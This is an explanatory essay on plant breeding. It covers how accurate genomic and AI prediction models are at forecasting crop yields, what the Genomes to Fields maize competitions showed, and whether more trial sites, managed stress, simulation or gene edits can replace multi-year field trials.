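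Researchers test a model on lines they left out of the training set and usually report the correlation between predicted and measured yields. Measured yields depend partly on chance, so this correlation is lower than selection accuracy, which compares predictions with true genetic values. Dividing the correlation by the square root of heritability estimates selection accuracy. In *Optimizing genomic predictions in maize using a diversity panel and a multiparental population*, a model's predictions of grain yield had a correlation of 0.39 with measured yields and an estimated accuracy of 0.50.

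### Known and new lines in known and new environments

A model's score depends heavily on what the researchers left out of its training data. Breeders call one site in one year an "environment", so next year's trial is a new environment even in the same field. Acharya, Garcia-Abadillo and colleagues (2026), in *Reaction norm modeling of high-dimensional genomic and environmental data improves prediction accuracy*, tested models on four tasks, using data from more than 3,200 wheat lines that breeders in North Carolina had grown in 25 environments. They reported these correlations for the best model.

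| Task | What breeders could skip | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Known lines in known environments | Some plots in a trial | Up to 0.55 (grain density) |
| New lines in known environments | Some lines in a trial | 0.41 (yield) |
| Known lines in new environments | Another site or year of testing | Up to 0.45 (plant height) |
| New lines in new environments | The first field test of a new line | 0.10–0.20 (all four traits) |

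The top three rows give results for different traits, so only large differences between them are meaningful. The last row covers every trait in the study, including yield, and its scores are far lower than the others.

A high score on the first task is weak evidence that a model can predict a new line in a new year, because the first task gives it information it won't have then. If a line did well at six sites, it will probably do well at a seventh, whatever its DNA. If its neighbours in a trial did badly, the line probably did too. For a new line next year, the model has only marker effects estimated from other plants in other weather.

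Prediction accuracy drops similarly in other crops. *Genomic prediction for grain yield and biotic stress resistance in field pea* reports a correlation of 0.56 for yield when researchers split their data into five parts and predicted each from the other four. When they left out a whole year, the correlation fell to 0.38 for lines also grown in other years and 0.34 for new lines. These are averages, and the results varied widely between years.

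In maize, prediction accuracy depends heavily on whether the training data include the tester, the parent that breeders cross with each new line to judge it. Osatohanmwen and colleagues predicted 2023 hybrid yields from earlier trials. Correlations between predicted and actual yields were 0.71 to 0.75 when the testers were in the training data and only 0.33 to 0.40 when they were not. The higher correlations probably reflect how well each tester's offspring usually do. Knowing that helps a company compare hybrids from different testers but is less useful for choosing among new lines crossed with the same tester.

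Researchers label these tasks inconsistently, so readers can easily confuse them. Acharya and colleagues use "CV1" for new lines in known environments, but the pea study uses it for new lines in new environments. In *Phenomics-derived temporal maize health and environmental index enhance physiology-informed genomic prediction*, CV1 measures how well the model fits its training data, which isn't prediction.

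### The Genomes to Fields competition

The best public test of prediction in a new year is a competition run by Genomes to Fields, an American maize research project, and described in *Global Genotype by Environment Prediction Competition* (Washburn, Varela and colleagues, 2024). The organisers gave entrants yields from 2014 to 2021 and asked them to predict the still unpublished yields from 2022. The training data covered 4,683 hybrids in 217 environments. The test set covered 548 hybrids in 26 environments, and only 8% of those hybrids had been in earlier trials.

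The organisers also supplied DNA data at 437,214 positions, along with soil tests, field management and daily weather. The weather data included the 2022 season itself, which a breeder choosing lines the previous winter would not have had. All the test sites had also appeared in earlier years. Having that season's weather and familiar sites made the task easier than predicting next year's harvest at a new site.

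Of the 128 teams that registered, 30 submitted predictions. The organisers ranked them by root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual yield), calculated for each environment and then averaged. The winner, a team from the seed company Corteva, had an error of 2.33 tonnes per hectare, about 23% of the average yield. The correlation between its predictions and actual yields within each environment averaged 0.36.

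The winning team averaged two models. One was a simple GBLUP model that added a genetic value to an effect for the site and its management. The other predicted each environment's average yield separately, using weather, soil and past yields at the site, and then added genetic values from a more complex model. To predict the average yields, the team combined two kinds of regression with a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees. The team later concluded that the simple GBLUP model probably contributed most to the ranking of hybrids within each environment.

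The second-placed team used no DNA data. Its error was 2.35 tonnes, almost the same as the winner's, but it had no correlation score within environments, probably because it predicted the same yield for every hybrid at a site. Such a model might help a grain merchant estimate the harvest, but a breeder could not use it to choose between hybrids. The contest's scoring rewarded teams for predicting site averages, which vary much more than the yields of different hybrids at any one site.

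Washburn and colleagues' main results don't include a simple baseline, but Potze, van Eeuwijk and Athanasiadis (2026) later ran standard linear models on the same data in *MixINN*. The table gives correlations within each environment and errors across all environments combined, so the winner's error differs slightly from its official score.

| Model | Information used | Correlation within environments | Error, tonnes per hectare |
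|---|---|---|---|
| GBLUP | DNA | 0.26 | 3.05 |
| G×EBLUP, GBLUP with environments added | DNA, weather, soil, management | 0.38 | 2.90 |
| Second place in the contest | Weather, soil, management | None | 2.46 |
| Winner of the contest | DNA, weather, soil, management | 0.36 | 2.46 |
| MixINN | DNA, weather, soil, management | 0.41 | 2.46 |

The winner's error was 19% lower than plain GBLUP's, but most of that advantage probably came from predicting site averages. The winner ranked hybrids no better than G×EBLUP, a linear method published in 2014.

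Nearly every team underestimated yields at the highest-yielding site, in Wisconsin, and predictions were generally too close to the average. This is a problem for anyone hoping to skip trial years, because breeders want several years of data partly to see how lines do in unusual years.

*Genomes to fields 2024 maize genotype by environment prediction competition* (Chen, Washburn and colleagues, 2026) describes a second contest, in which entrants made predictions for 1,063 hybrids at 23 sites. This time the organisers scored teams by the average correlation, so a team could not win by predicting only site averages. The training data had grown to about 180,000 plots.

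### Deep learning models from 2025 and 2026

Several newer models use deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers to find patterns that a sum of marker effects would miss. Deep learning had no clear advantage in the 2022 contest. The table shows tests of four later models. All scores are correlations, but they come from different data and tasks, so only scores within a row are comparable.

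| Model | Left out of training | Score | Best linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixINN | All of 2022 and most of the hybrids tested that year | 0.41, maize yield | 0.38 |
| 2NPLGBM (decision trees, not deep learning) | All of 2023 and some testers | 0.33, maize yield | 0.40 |
| ResGene-T | A random tenth of varieties at a time | 0.43, average of ten traits | 0.37 |
| DPCformer | A random tenth of hybrids | 0.91, maize ear weight in Henan | Not tested |

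MixINN had the most realistic test. To build it, Potze and colleagues first used a linear model to split each yield into the hybrid's general quality, the environment's average, the interaction between the two, and noise. They then trained neural networks to predict the first three parts from DNA, weather, soil and management, and added the predictions together. This kept the large differences between environments from obscuring the smaller ones between hybrids.

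The 20% of 2022 hybrids that MixINN ranked highest would have yielded 5.8% more than the average, compared with about 5% more for the top 20% ranked by G×EBLUP. That is a difference of roughly 80 kilograms per hectare. Some of it may come from the amount of training data, because G×EBLUP needed so much memory that Potze and colleagues could train it on only 40% of the records. They also gave every model the actual weather of 2022.

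*2NPLGBM* gives each marker two numbers, one for the ordinary effect of each copy and one for the effect of carrying two different versions. LightGBM, a program that builds decision trees one after another, then searches for combinations that matter. The method predicted flowering dates better than linear models did, but the best linear model predicted yield better when the testers were unknown. The paper lists the start-up Heritable Agriculture as an author affiliation.

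Pathak, Ahuja and de Sturler's *ResGene-T* (2026) arranges a plant's markers as a stack of small images and gives them to a network designed for pictures. Markers that are far apart on the chromosomes end up close together in the stack, so the network can combine them in its first layers. Across ten traits in soybean, rice and sorghum, its average correlation was 0.43, compared with 0.32 for rrBLUP and 0.37 for a support vector machine, both of which simply add up marker effects. For soybean yield, however, rrBLUP was the best of the nine models. Pathak and colleagues tried 16 settings of ResGene-T for each trait and kept the best, which may have inflated its average.

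Deng, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the highest scores in *DPCformer*, including 0.91 for maize ear weight and 0.84 for rice height. They compared the model only with other machine-learning methods, and its lead over the next best for ear weight was about 1%. The maize hybrids came from crosses among 1,428 inbred lines and were split at random into training and test sets, so most test hybrids probably had a parent, or at least close relatives, in the training data. They did not hold out whole years or sites, so the scores can't show whether breeders could skip a season.

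*LSTM-attention-guided graph neural networks for integrated genotype–Environment modeling in maize yield prediction* describes another neural network that clearly beat the 2022 contest winner, with an error of 2.21 tonnes against 2.46. But this error is calculated across all environments together, so a model can lower it just by predicting site averages better.

Suppose, as a rough example, that heritability in a trial at one site is 0.5. Growing the lines there gives an accuracy of 0.71, the square root of 0.5. A prediction that correlates at 0.41 with measured yields has an accuracy of 0.41 ÷ 0.71, or 0.58, which is 82% of the trial's accuracy. If replacing the trial with this prediction cut the breeding cycle from four years to three, yearly gain would rise by about 9%. With the correlations of 0.10 to 0.20 from North Carolina's wheat, accuracy would be only 0.14 to 0.28, and yearly gain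 would fall by roughly half to three-quarters, even with the shorter cycle. Breeders who skip all their trials and cross new parents every year can accept a much lower accuracy, at least for a few cycles.

### DNA language models and AI agents

A DNA language model learns from genomes much as a chatbot's model learns from text. Researchers train it on long stretches of DNA, without any field data, and then use it for tasks such as finding working parts of the genome. *PlantBiMoE* (2025) describes one for plants, tested on 31 datasets with sequences of 50 to 6,000 letters. Those tests concern the DNA itself and don't measure how well the model predicts yield, which depends on many genes across billions of letters and on the weather.

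Most breeders also lack the data that such a model needs. *A Linear-Transformer Hybrid for SNP-Based Genotype-to-Phenotype Prediction in Grapevine* (2026) points out that researchers train many DNA models on full sequences, while most breeding programmes buy cheaper marker data. Still, DNA models could eventually slow the loss of accuracy over repeated breeding cycles if they can identify the changes in DNA that affect yield, and not just markers near them.

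General-purpose AI agents could build and compare prediction models much faster than the contest's teams did. How much this would help depends on whether accuracy is limited mainly by the models or by the data. The top ten entries in the 2022 contest included very different methods, but their errors were within 0.22 tonnes of one another. Averaging the predictions of the top two teams cut the winner's error by less than 2%. These results suggest that the data limited accuracy more than the models did, although MixINN shows that better models can still improve the ranking. Agents could also clean old trial records, which are often messy.

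### Simulated seasons

A crop growth model simulates a plant's development day by day. It uses temperature, sunshine, rain, soil, sowing date and fertiliser to calculate how the leaves grow, how much water the roots take up, when the crop flowers and how much grain it produces. To compare varieties, the user also needs figures for each one, such as how much warmth it needs before it flowers. Breeders usually get these figures by growing the variety. For a new line, they would have to predict them from its DNA.

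Breeders can't know next year's weather, but they could run a crop model on the weather of each of the past 30 years and choose lines that do well in most of those years. If the simulated rankings were right, this might replace several seasons of trials. But the simulation would cover only the hazards built into the model, which would not include a new strain of rust.

Researchers have checked simulations against real plots, with modest results. The organisers of the maize contest gave entrants figures from APSIM, a widely used crop growth model, for most of the environments. These figures were the same for every hybrid at a site, so they described the season rather than the plants. One team combined deep learning with a deterministic model, which uses fixed equations. The team came seventh, with an error of 2.43 tonnes, but its correlation within environments was only 0.15, so its predictions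 of how well a site would do were much more useful than its rankings of hybrids.

A statistical model can also replace a trial. *Gaussian Process Modeling with Genotype × Environment Kernels for Wheat Performance Prediction* (Friedli, Steinert and colleagues, 2025) uses data from official Swiss trials of 98 winter wheats in 263 environments. Its model predicts a yield by giving more weight to results from similar varieties and similar weather. For environments left out of the training data, the model's typical error was about 1.1 tonnes per hectare, compared with about 1.3 tonnes for guessing the overall average.

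When Friedli and colleagues added a single yield from each new environment, the error fell to about 0.64 tonnes. That one yield shows whether the season at the site was good or bad, which the weather data had shown only roughly. It is much less useful for identifying the best variety, and DNA data contributed little to these predictions. Breeders would also have to wait until harvest for that yield.

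Companies may have better simulators than these. Heritable and Syngenta both use simulated trials, but neither has given figures that let outsiders compare its rankings with those from real plots. A company could test its simulator convincingly by publishing a ranking of new lines before sowing and comparing it with the harvest at many sites.

### More measurements and fewer plots

Drones and cameras let breeders measure each plot many times during a season instead of relying mainly on grain weight at harvest. They can record when plants emerge, how tall they grow and how long the leaves stay green. They can also reveal a wet corner or a damaged row that would otherwise make a good line look poor. Acharya and colleagues cite research in which such measurements helped models capture differences between environments in wheat trials across the south-eastern United States.

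Better measurement increases yearly gain by making selection more accurate. In the rice programme of Cobb and colleagues, heritability was 0.3 and accuracy 0.55. If better measurement removed a third of the variation that does not come from genes, heritability would rise to 0.39 and accuracy to 0.63. Yearly gain would rise by 14%, from about 114 to 130 kilograms per hectare, with the same four-year cycle. Cameras could also save time if midsummer images predicted yield well enough for breeders to choose lines before harvest and send seed to a winter nursery without waiting for the final results. Breeders would still need most of the growing season.

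Sparse testing saves plots by growing each line at only some of the sites, with different lines at different sites. A model then predicts how each line would perform at the other sites, using the line's own results and those of its relatives. This is the easiest of the four prediction tasks, so breeders can rely on these predictions more than on those for a new year.

Nebraska's first multi-site trial, with 285 lines at seven sites, takes 1,995 plots. The table compares this with two sparse designs from which the breeders keep the best 56 lines. It assumes that the combined effect of noise and site differences in a single plot has three times the variance of the lines' true genetic values. Relative gain is accuracy multiplied by selection intensity. For simplicity, the accuracies exclude information from relatives.

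| Design | Lines | Sites per line | Plots | Accuracy | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every line at every site | 285 | 7 | 1,995 | 0.84 | 1.18 |
| Sparse, with fewer plots | 285 | 3 | 855 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Sparse, with more lines | 665 | 3 | 1,995 | 0.71 | 1.30 |

The smaller design uses 57% fewer plots but loses 15% of the gain. If the breeders instead use those plots for extra lines, the gain is 10% higher than in the full trial. Information from relatives should improve both sparse designs, because the results from a line's siblings at the other four sites help predict how it would have performed there.

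When breeders plant fewer plots, their costs fall by a smaller proportion. CIMMYT's maize breeders test only half of their new lines in the field but save less than half of their costs, probably because they still have to produce every line and read its DNA.

Sparse testing might also save a season early in the process, when seed is scarce. Nebraska's first yield plots, in year 6, are all at one site. The breeders could spread the same number of plots over seven sites, with related lines at each. Every line would still need only one plot, but the breeders would learn a year earlier which families do well across the state. They might then be able to drop one of the later trials, if the model could distinguish well enough between lines in the same family.

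### Old trial records and new plants

Many breeders object that prediction models need a constant supply of fresh field data. New lines carry new combinations of genes, and a model trained on other plants may fail to predict how they perform. *Optimizing genomic predictions in maize using a diversity panel and a multiparental population* reports that a model trained and tested on a diverse set of inbred lines predicted their male flowering dates with a correlation of 0.75. When the researchers trained it on a different maize population instead, the correlation fell to 0.19. For grain yield, it fell only from 0.39 to 0.33, and training on both populations raised it to 0.41, so data from less related plants can still help.

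That result supports the usual reply to the objection, which is that breeders and officials have decades of trial results that few people have used for prediction. The Swiss trials go back to 1990. *Regression approaches for modelling genotype-environment interaction and making predictions into unseen environments* (Hrachov, Piepho and colleagues, 2025) uses historical records of rice trials in Bangladesh. Even the maize project's data, which anyone can download, had fewer users than it could have. Washburn and colleagues explain that the files were large and complicated, and many potential users didn't know about them.

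Old records are most useful for their long run of different seasons, which breeders cannot produce quickly. Official trials cover many seasons but few varieties. Switzerland's data, for example, cover 98 varieties over 34 years. A breeding programme's own records often cover more lines over fewer seasons, like North Carolina's records of 3,200 lines in 25 environments. Combining the two could help a model separate the effects of genes from those of weather, provided that the breeders kept seed of the old lines and can still read their DNA.

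Data from past trials cannot replace all new trials, because they help least with the newest lines, which breeders most need to judge. But they could reduce the amount of new testing. The Chinese AI agent for mung bean breeding already relies on data from earlier trials. If other programmes can reuse their records in the same way, they might need one season of new plots instead of two or three. They could test this by withholding the results after the first year of a past trial from a model, having it choose lines, and comparing its choices with the withheld results.

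## Whether more trial sites can replace more trial years

Breeders could also try to finish testing in one season by using many more sites. A company that tests wheat at ten sites for three years might instead test it at a hundred sites for one, which would save two years if the results were as reliable. This would work for some crops, but for wheat and maize in Germany, testing at even an unlimited number of sites for one season would be less reliable than testing at ten sites for three years.

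A good or bad season doesn't distort a trial's results if it affects every variety equally, because breeders compare varieties grown side by side. In German official trials, differences between sites and seasons accounted for 76% of the variation in yield, and differences between varieties for 9% (Laidig, Piepho and colleagues, 2016, *Breeding progress, environmental variation and correlation of winter wheat yield and quality traits*). The 76% cancels out when all the varieties grow in the same trials. The remaining 15% can mislead breeders, because it comes from varieties responding differently to the same conditions and from differences between plots.

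### The error in a variety's average

Suppose breeders grow a variety at l sites in each of y years, with r plots at each site, and average the yields. The error in that average has this variance:

Error variance = V(GL)/l + V(GY)/y + V(GLY)/(l × y) + V(e)/(l × y × r)

The square root of the error variance is the typical size of the error. G stands for genotype, L for location and Y for year.

| Term | What it measures | What reduces it |
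|---|---|---|
| V(GL) | How far varieties do better or worse than usual at particular sites, year after year | More sites |
| V(GY) | How far they do better or worse than usual in particular years, at all sites | More years |
| V(GLY) | How far they do better or worse than usual at one site in one year, for example after a local storm | More sites or years |
| V(e) | Differences between plots of the same variety in the same field | More plots, sites or years |

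As the number of sites grows, every term shrinks towards zero except V(GY)/y. A dry spring across a whole country may favour varieties with deep roots at every site. Trials at a hundred sites would measure that advantage precisely, but they could not show that it disappears in a wet year. *Principles of Cultivar Development* (2024) explains that breeders treat the years of a trial as a random sample because they can choose their sites but not their seasons.

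Extra plots in the same field help least. Utz and Laidig (1989) calculated in *Genetic and environmental variability of yields in the official FRG variety performance tests* that, for a typical cereal, 1,000 plots of a variety in one field are about as informative as one plot in each of two fields.

### Ten sites or a hundred

Official trials have run long enough to provide estimates of each term. Utz and Laidig published estimates for German winter wheat in 1976–83. *Assessing the between-country genetic correlation in maize yield* (Malik, Buntaran and colleagues, 2022) covers German maize in 1987–2016, and *50 years of rice breeding in Bangladesh* (Rahman, Malik and colleagues, 2023) covers winter rice from 2001 to 2021. The table gives the variances in (100 kg/ha)². V(G) is the variance of the varieties' true genetic values. The last row combines two terms, for three plots per site, because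 the maize study reports them together.

| Variance | Winter wheat, Germany | Maize, Germany | Winter rice, Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| V(G) | 9.2 | 11.3 | 11.5 |
| V(GL) | 2.2 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| V(GY) | 3.4 | 5.1 | 1.8 |
| V(GLY) + V(e)/3 | 18.3 | 27.8 | 34.6 |

For wheat at ten sites in one year, the error variance is 2.2/10 + 3.4/1 + 18.3/10, or 5.45. Its square root is 2.33, so the typical error is 233 kilograms per hectare. The next table gives the typical error for each design, with selection accuracy in brackets.

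| Design | Plots per variety | Winter wheat | Maize | Winter rice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 sites, 1 year | 30 | 233 kg (0.79) | 288 kg (0.76) | 238 kg (0.82) |
| 100 sites, 1 year | 300 | 190 kg (0.85) | 233 kg (0.82) | 148 kg (0.92) |
| Unlimited sites, 1 year | Unlimited | 184 kg (0.85) | 226 kg (0.83) | 134 kg (0.93) |
| 10 sites, 3 years | 90 | 140 kg (0.91) | 175 kg (0.89) | 147 kg (0.92) |

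In wheat, going from ten sites to a hundred cuts the error by 43 kilograms. Staying at ten sites for two more years cuts it by 93 kilograms and takes less than a third as many plots. In rice, trials at a hundred sites in one year are as accurate as trials at ten sites over three years, so a breeder with enough money could save two years.

Suppose one German wheat variety truly yields 5% more than another (about 340 kilograms per hectare at the time of those trials). A one-year trial at ten sites would rank the lower-yielding one higher about 15% of the time. Running the trial at a hundred sites for one year would reduce that to 10%, and running it at ten sites for three years would reduce it to 4%.

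Rankings have changed in this way in real trials. A guide by the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, gives results for Italian wheats at 14 sites. Over two years, a variety called Pascal came first with 6.42 tonnes per hectare, ahead of Genio with 6.28. Over four other years at the same sites, Genio yielded 6.70 tonnes and Pascal 6.40. The guide recommends two or preferably three years of trials for annual crops.

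Companies already use many sites as well as several years. The German company DSV runs its three yearly stages of wheat trials at up to 20 sites a year in Germany and three neighbouring countries (Gundala, Witte and colleagues, 2026, *Optimizing phenotypic data analysis strategies to enhance genomic prediction*).

### When one season is enough

Utz and Laidig want trials to reach a heritability above 0.8, which corresponds to a selection accuracy of about 0.9, before anyone recommends a variety to farmers. With unlimited sites in one season, heritability is V(G) ÷ (V(G) + V(GY)), which can reach 0.8 only if V(GY) is no more than a quarter of V(G).

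The table applies this test to ten crops, again with three plots per site. The rice figures use estimates from Rahman and colleagues, the maize figures use those from Malik and colleagues, and the rest use those from Utz and Laidig.

| Crop | V(GY) ÷ V(G) | Highest possible accuracy in one season | Sites needed for a heritability of 0.8 in one season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monsoon rice, Bangladesh | 0.06 | 0.97 | 8 |
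| Forage peas, Germany | 0.10 | 0.95 | 4 |
| Oilseed rape, Germany | 0.15 | 0.93 | 12 |
| Sugar beet, Germany | 0.16 | 0.93 | 13 |
| Winter rice, Bangladesh | 0.16 | 0.93 | 37 |
| Spring oats, Germany | 0.18 | 0.92 | 31 |
| Winter wheat, Germany | 0.37 | 0.85 | Impossible |
| Maize, Germany | 0.45 | 0.83 | Impossible |
| Late potatoes, Germany | 0.60 | 0.79 | Impossible |
| Spring wheat, Germany | 1.11 | 0.69 | Impossible |

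Whether more sites can replace more years therefore depends on the crop and the region. Breeders of oilseed rape or sugar beet could learn enough about yield from one season of trials at many sites, but breeders of spring wheat would learn far too little.

These estimates are rough, because a few years of trials provide little information about how much years differ. Utz and Laidig estimated V(GY) for winter wheat in six overlapping three-year periods and got values from 1.0 to 8.6. One season would have been enough according to the 1980–82 estimate, but in the 1981–83 estimate V(GY) was larger than V(G). Some of this variation is probably chance, but a breeder planning a single season would not know which kind of period was coming.

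The rice figures may also be too optimistic for farm conditions. Bangladesh's breeders ran the trials on favourable land at research stations, with fertiliser and pesticides, and imposed no stress. Varieties may change rank more from year to year in fields that flood or dry out. The trials also compared varieties released over half a century, which probably differ more than a breeder's new lines do. With smaller genetic differences, the same year effects would make the lines harder to rank correctly.

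Breeders need less certainty to choose parents than to release a variety. Atlin and colleagues argue that one or two years of trials at a modest but representative set of sites provide most of the accuracy breeders need to choose parents. The German wheat figures support this argument, since one year at ten sites gives 87% of the accuracy of three years. If skipping the other two years shortened the breeding cycle from seven years to five, yearly genetic gain would rise by about 22%.

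Even for finished varieties, the gain from an earlier release may outweigh some mistakes in selection. Laidig and colleagues found that breeding raised German wheat yields by about 56 kilograms per hectare a year, so releasing every variety two years earlier would put farmers about 112 kilograms per hectare ahead. If breeders release the best fifth of their candidates, then by the breeder's equation, choosing them after one year at a hundred sites instead of three years at ten would lower the average yield of the released varieties by about 26 kilograms per hectare. Choosing them after one year at only ten sites would lower it by about 49 kilograms.

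Wheat farmers might therefore gain on average from shorter trials, even though the trials would be less accurate. But this calculation covers only yield, and a farmer grows only a few varieties at a time. A variety that fails in a wet year could cost that farmer far more than the average gain.

### Other climates in the same year

Breeders could make one season more informative by choosing sites that don't share the same weather. If they divide their sites equally among k regions, the year term for one season becomes:

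V(GY) × (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) ÷ k

Here ρ is the correlation between regions in how the season changes the ranking of varieties. If ρ is 1, extra regions do not reduce the term. If ρ is 0, two regions in one year reduce it as much as two years in one region.

Malik and colleagues estimated this correlation for maize in Germany and Poland. The two countries tended to have good and bad maize years together, with a correlation of 0.81 between their yearly effects on yield. But the season's effects on the ranking of varieties had a correlation of only 0.13. Over the long run, varieties performed similarly in the two countries, with a genetic correlation of 0.89, so German breeders can learn a lot from Polish trials.

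With these figures, splitting an unlimited number of sites between Germany and Poland would raise the highest possible accuracy for Germany in one season from 0.83 to about 0.86. A second year in Germany would raise it to 0.90. Adding Poland helps less because its long-run ranking isn't quite the same as Germany's. The estimated correlation of 0.13 is also very uncertain, with a standard error of 0.34. If the true correlation is well over 0.5, which is possible, the Polish sites would add much less.

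Breeders may be able to find contrasting conditions without going abroad. Zorić, Gunjača and Šimić (2016), in *Genotypic and environmental variability of yield from seven different crops*, found that the sources of variation in yield had similar relative sizes in Croatia and in countries four to six times larger. They concluded that varieties can respond as differently within Croatia as across a wider area, if breeders sample Croatia's environments well.

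Running trials in both hemispheres would give breeders two growing seasons in one calendar year. Southern African farmers harvest maize in the first half of the year, and Mexican farmers harvest their main crop in the second half. To use both seasons in the same year, a breeder would need enough seed to sow the Mexican trial before the African results were in. Atlin and colleagues report that maize trials in subtropical Mexico and southern Africa give closely matching results, so trials in one region can help predict performance in the other.

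Running trials in both hemispheres to fit two seasons into a year works only where the two regions suit the same varieties. Wheat bred for German winters would face different day lengths, diseases and temperatures in most of the southern hemisphere. The two seasons also may not be fully independent, because El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, affects weather in both hemispheres.

### Drought on demand

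Breeders can test how lines cope with drought without waiting for a dry year. In a managed-stress trial, they grow maize in the dry season and stop irrigating it around flowering. In rainy places, they can roll a shelter over the plots before it rains. By also growing the same lines nearby with full irrigation, they learn in one year how each line performs in wet and dry conditions. If drought strikes the region one year in five, they can give the dry plots a fifth of the weight when they rank the lines.

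Managing drought in a trial makes the results depend less on that year's weather, but it also makes each plot less informative. *Genetic gains in early maturing maize hybrids* reports on trials of CIMMYT's hybrids for southern Africa. Under managed drought, the variance in yield that the model didn't explain was 4.7 times the genetic variance, compared with 2.4 times in trials with good growing conditions or natural stress. If plot error accounted for the whole difference, a breeder would need about twice as many plots to judge lines as accurately under drought.

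A managed drought also reproduces only the kind of drought the breeder planned. Stopping irrigation at flowering gives breeders little information about how a variety would perform in a dry spring, or in a heatwave followed by heavy rain just before harvest. Breeders could add trials with other treatments, such as late sowing or deliberate infection with a known disease, but each requires more plots and covers only a hazard they have thought of.

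### Replaying past weather

Simulated trials using past weather could cover more kinds of season than a rain shelter can. After one large season of field trials, breeders could use the simulations to correct each line's results for that season's weather. For German wheat or maize at a hundred sites, the simulation model would have to explain nearly half of the genotype-by-year variance, V(GY), for one season's results to be as accurate as those from three years at ten sites.

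To learn how varieties respond to weather, a model needs data from many different seasons. The American maize data that Potze and colleagues used to train MixINN came from many sites but only eight seasons. The tuning of each model depended heavily on which year they held back for checking, so they averaged predictions from models trained with different years left out. Planting more sites next year would give such a model many more plots to learn from but only one more season.

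### Rare weather and disease

The error formula describes ordinary variation between years, but a short series of trials may miss rare events. If a severe drought strikes a region one year in ten, a single season of trials has a 10% chance of including one, and three seasons have a 27% chance. Even ten seasons would include no severe drought about a third of the time.

Adding trial sites can raise the chance of testing a crop under drought in a given season. If droughts struck five regions independently, one season with sites in all five would have a 41% chance of including a drought, a higher chance than three years in one region would give. Atlin and colleagues mention drought-tolerant maize hybrids that went through more than 10,000 trials across the American Corn Belt. Across that many trials and that large an area, some plots are likely to be short of water in most years.

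Diseases are harder to observe in one season, because the weather can suppress them across a whole country. *Genotype and environment interaction study shows fungal diseases and heat stress are detrimental* compares Swedish spring wheat grown with and without fungicide at five sites. The untreated wheat yielded 13.3% less than the treated wheat in 2017 but only 0.22% less in 2018. A breeder who tested new lines only in 2018 would have learned very little about which of them needed fungicide.

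Disease may also explain why Argentine wheat needs more years of trials when it isn't sprayed with fungicide. *Años requeridos para la evaluación a campo de cultivares comerciales de trigo* (Mójica, Abbate and colleagues, 2022) estimated how many years of trials give a 90% chance of detecting yield differences between varieties. Trials with fungicide needed three years. Without it, most groups of varieties needed four, and one needed more than five. The study analysed each site separately, so breeders who pooled results from all ten sites might need fewer years.

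No trial before release can test a variety against a strain of disease that hasn't arrived yet. Ethiopian breeders released a wheat called Digalu in 2005, and many farmers switched to it after an epidemic of yellow rust in 2010 ruined older varieties. Digalu also resisted Ug99, a strain of stem rust that had alarmed wheat breeders worldwide. In late 2013, a different strain of stem rust, TKTTF, spread through the southern districts of Bale and Arsi, and some fields of Digalu lost nearly their whole crop.

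Digalu had been on the market for eight years by then, so three extra years of trials before its release, or a hundred extra sites in Ethiopia, would probably not have revealed the weakness. Breeders can lower the risk by combining several resistance genes in one variety and by testing lines abroad, where other strains are already present. They can also keep replacement varieties ready, because three more years of trials after resistance has failed would leave farmers exposed for longer.

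## Whether edited or designed genes need less field testing

Breeders need many plots, sites and seasons because the differences they look for are small. An AI that found genetic changes with much larger effects could therefore save a lot of testing, much as Amodei expects for very effective medicines. This is plausible for traits such as disease resistance, where a single gene can determine whether a plant stays healthy. For yield, researchers have reported many large single-gene effects over the past twenty years, but hardly any of those genes have raised yields on farms.

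### How trial size depends on the effect

Suppose researchers edit one gene in a wheat variety and compare the edited line with the original. Plots of the same line differ in yield because of soil, pests and chance. If "noise" is the standard deviation of those yields, the difference between two averages of n plots each has a typical error of noise × √(2 ÷ n). For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, the effect must be about 2.8 times that error. Solving for n gives:

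Plots per line ≈ 16 × (noise ÷ effect)²

A 10% gain therefore needs 25 times fewer plots than a 2% gain. The table assumes that noise is 10% of the average yield.

| True gain in yield | Plots per line | Sites, with four plots of each line at each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,600 | 400 |
| 2% | 400 | 100 |
| 5% | 64 | 16 |
| 10% | 16 | 4 |
| 20% | 4 | 1 |

Large effects can be detected in fewer seasons, as well as with fewer plots. Based on the German wheat figures, a one-year trial at ten sites would rank two varieties in the wrong order only about 2% of the time if their true yields differed by 10%. If the true difference were 2%, the order would be wrong 34% of the time, and even unlimited sites in that year would only reduce this to 30%.

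Those error rates are for unrelated varieties. An edited line shares nearly all its genes with the original, so a dry spring should affect both in much the same way. Researchers may therefore learn more from one season about an edit than about a new variety. They still need to test at several sites and over several seasons if the edit's benefit depends on the weather.

### Resistance genes and yield genes

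Disease resistance often depends on a few genes with large effects. Breeders can infect young plants and see within weeks which stay healthy, without weighing any grain. *Gains through selection for grain yield in a winter wheat breeding program* reports that breeders have used DNA markers to combine several genes for resistance to leaf rust and powdery mildew. In the same study, selecting lines by markers alone did not improve yield. *Transgene effects vary among maize populations with implications for improving quantitative traits* describes a similar pattern in maize, where genetic engineers have succeeded with insect resistance but had difficulty with yield.

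Even a resistance gene needs some yield trials, because breeders must check that it doesn't reduce yield. Ruling out a 2% loss takes as many plots as detecting a 2% gain, about 400 per line in the example above. If the disease is common and severe, a company might accept the risk of a small loss, and then 16 or 64 plots would be enough. Small trials also can't show how long the resistance will last, as Ethiopia's farmers found with Digalu.

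Yield depends on thousands of genetic variants, most of them with tiny effects. Khaipho-Burch, Cooper and colleagues (2023) argue in a *Nature* comment, *Scale up trials to validate modified crops' benefits*, that probably no more than a handful of genes could greatly raise yield in healthy, unstressed crops. They reason that breeders have selected for yield so intensely that they have already picked up any variant with a large benefit across most environments. The dwarfing genes of the Green Revolution kept plants short, so strong winds were less likely to damage them. These genes did have a very large effect, but only in combination with more fertiliser.

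### The field record of yield genes

Papers have reported yield gains of 10–68% from changing one or a few genes in crops such as rice, maize and soybean. According to Khaipho-Burch and colleagues, breeders consider a gain of 1–5% in a single generation a breakthrough, and confirm such gains over several years at many sites. Many of the larger figures come from greenhouses or small field trials.

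Small trials tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. Suppose a gene truly raises yield by 2% and researchers test it with four plots per line. With the same noise as before, the typical error is 7%, so the result is statistically significant only if the measured gain is about 14% or more. Any team that reports a significant gain from such a trial has overstated the true gain at least sevenfold, even if it did nothing wrong.

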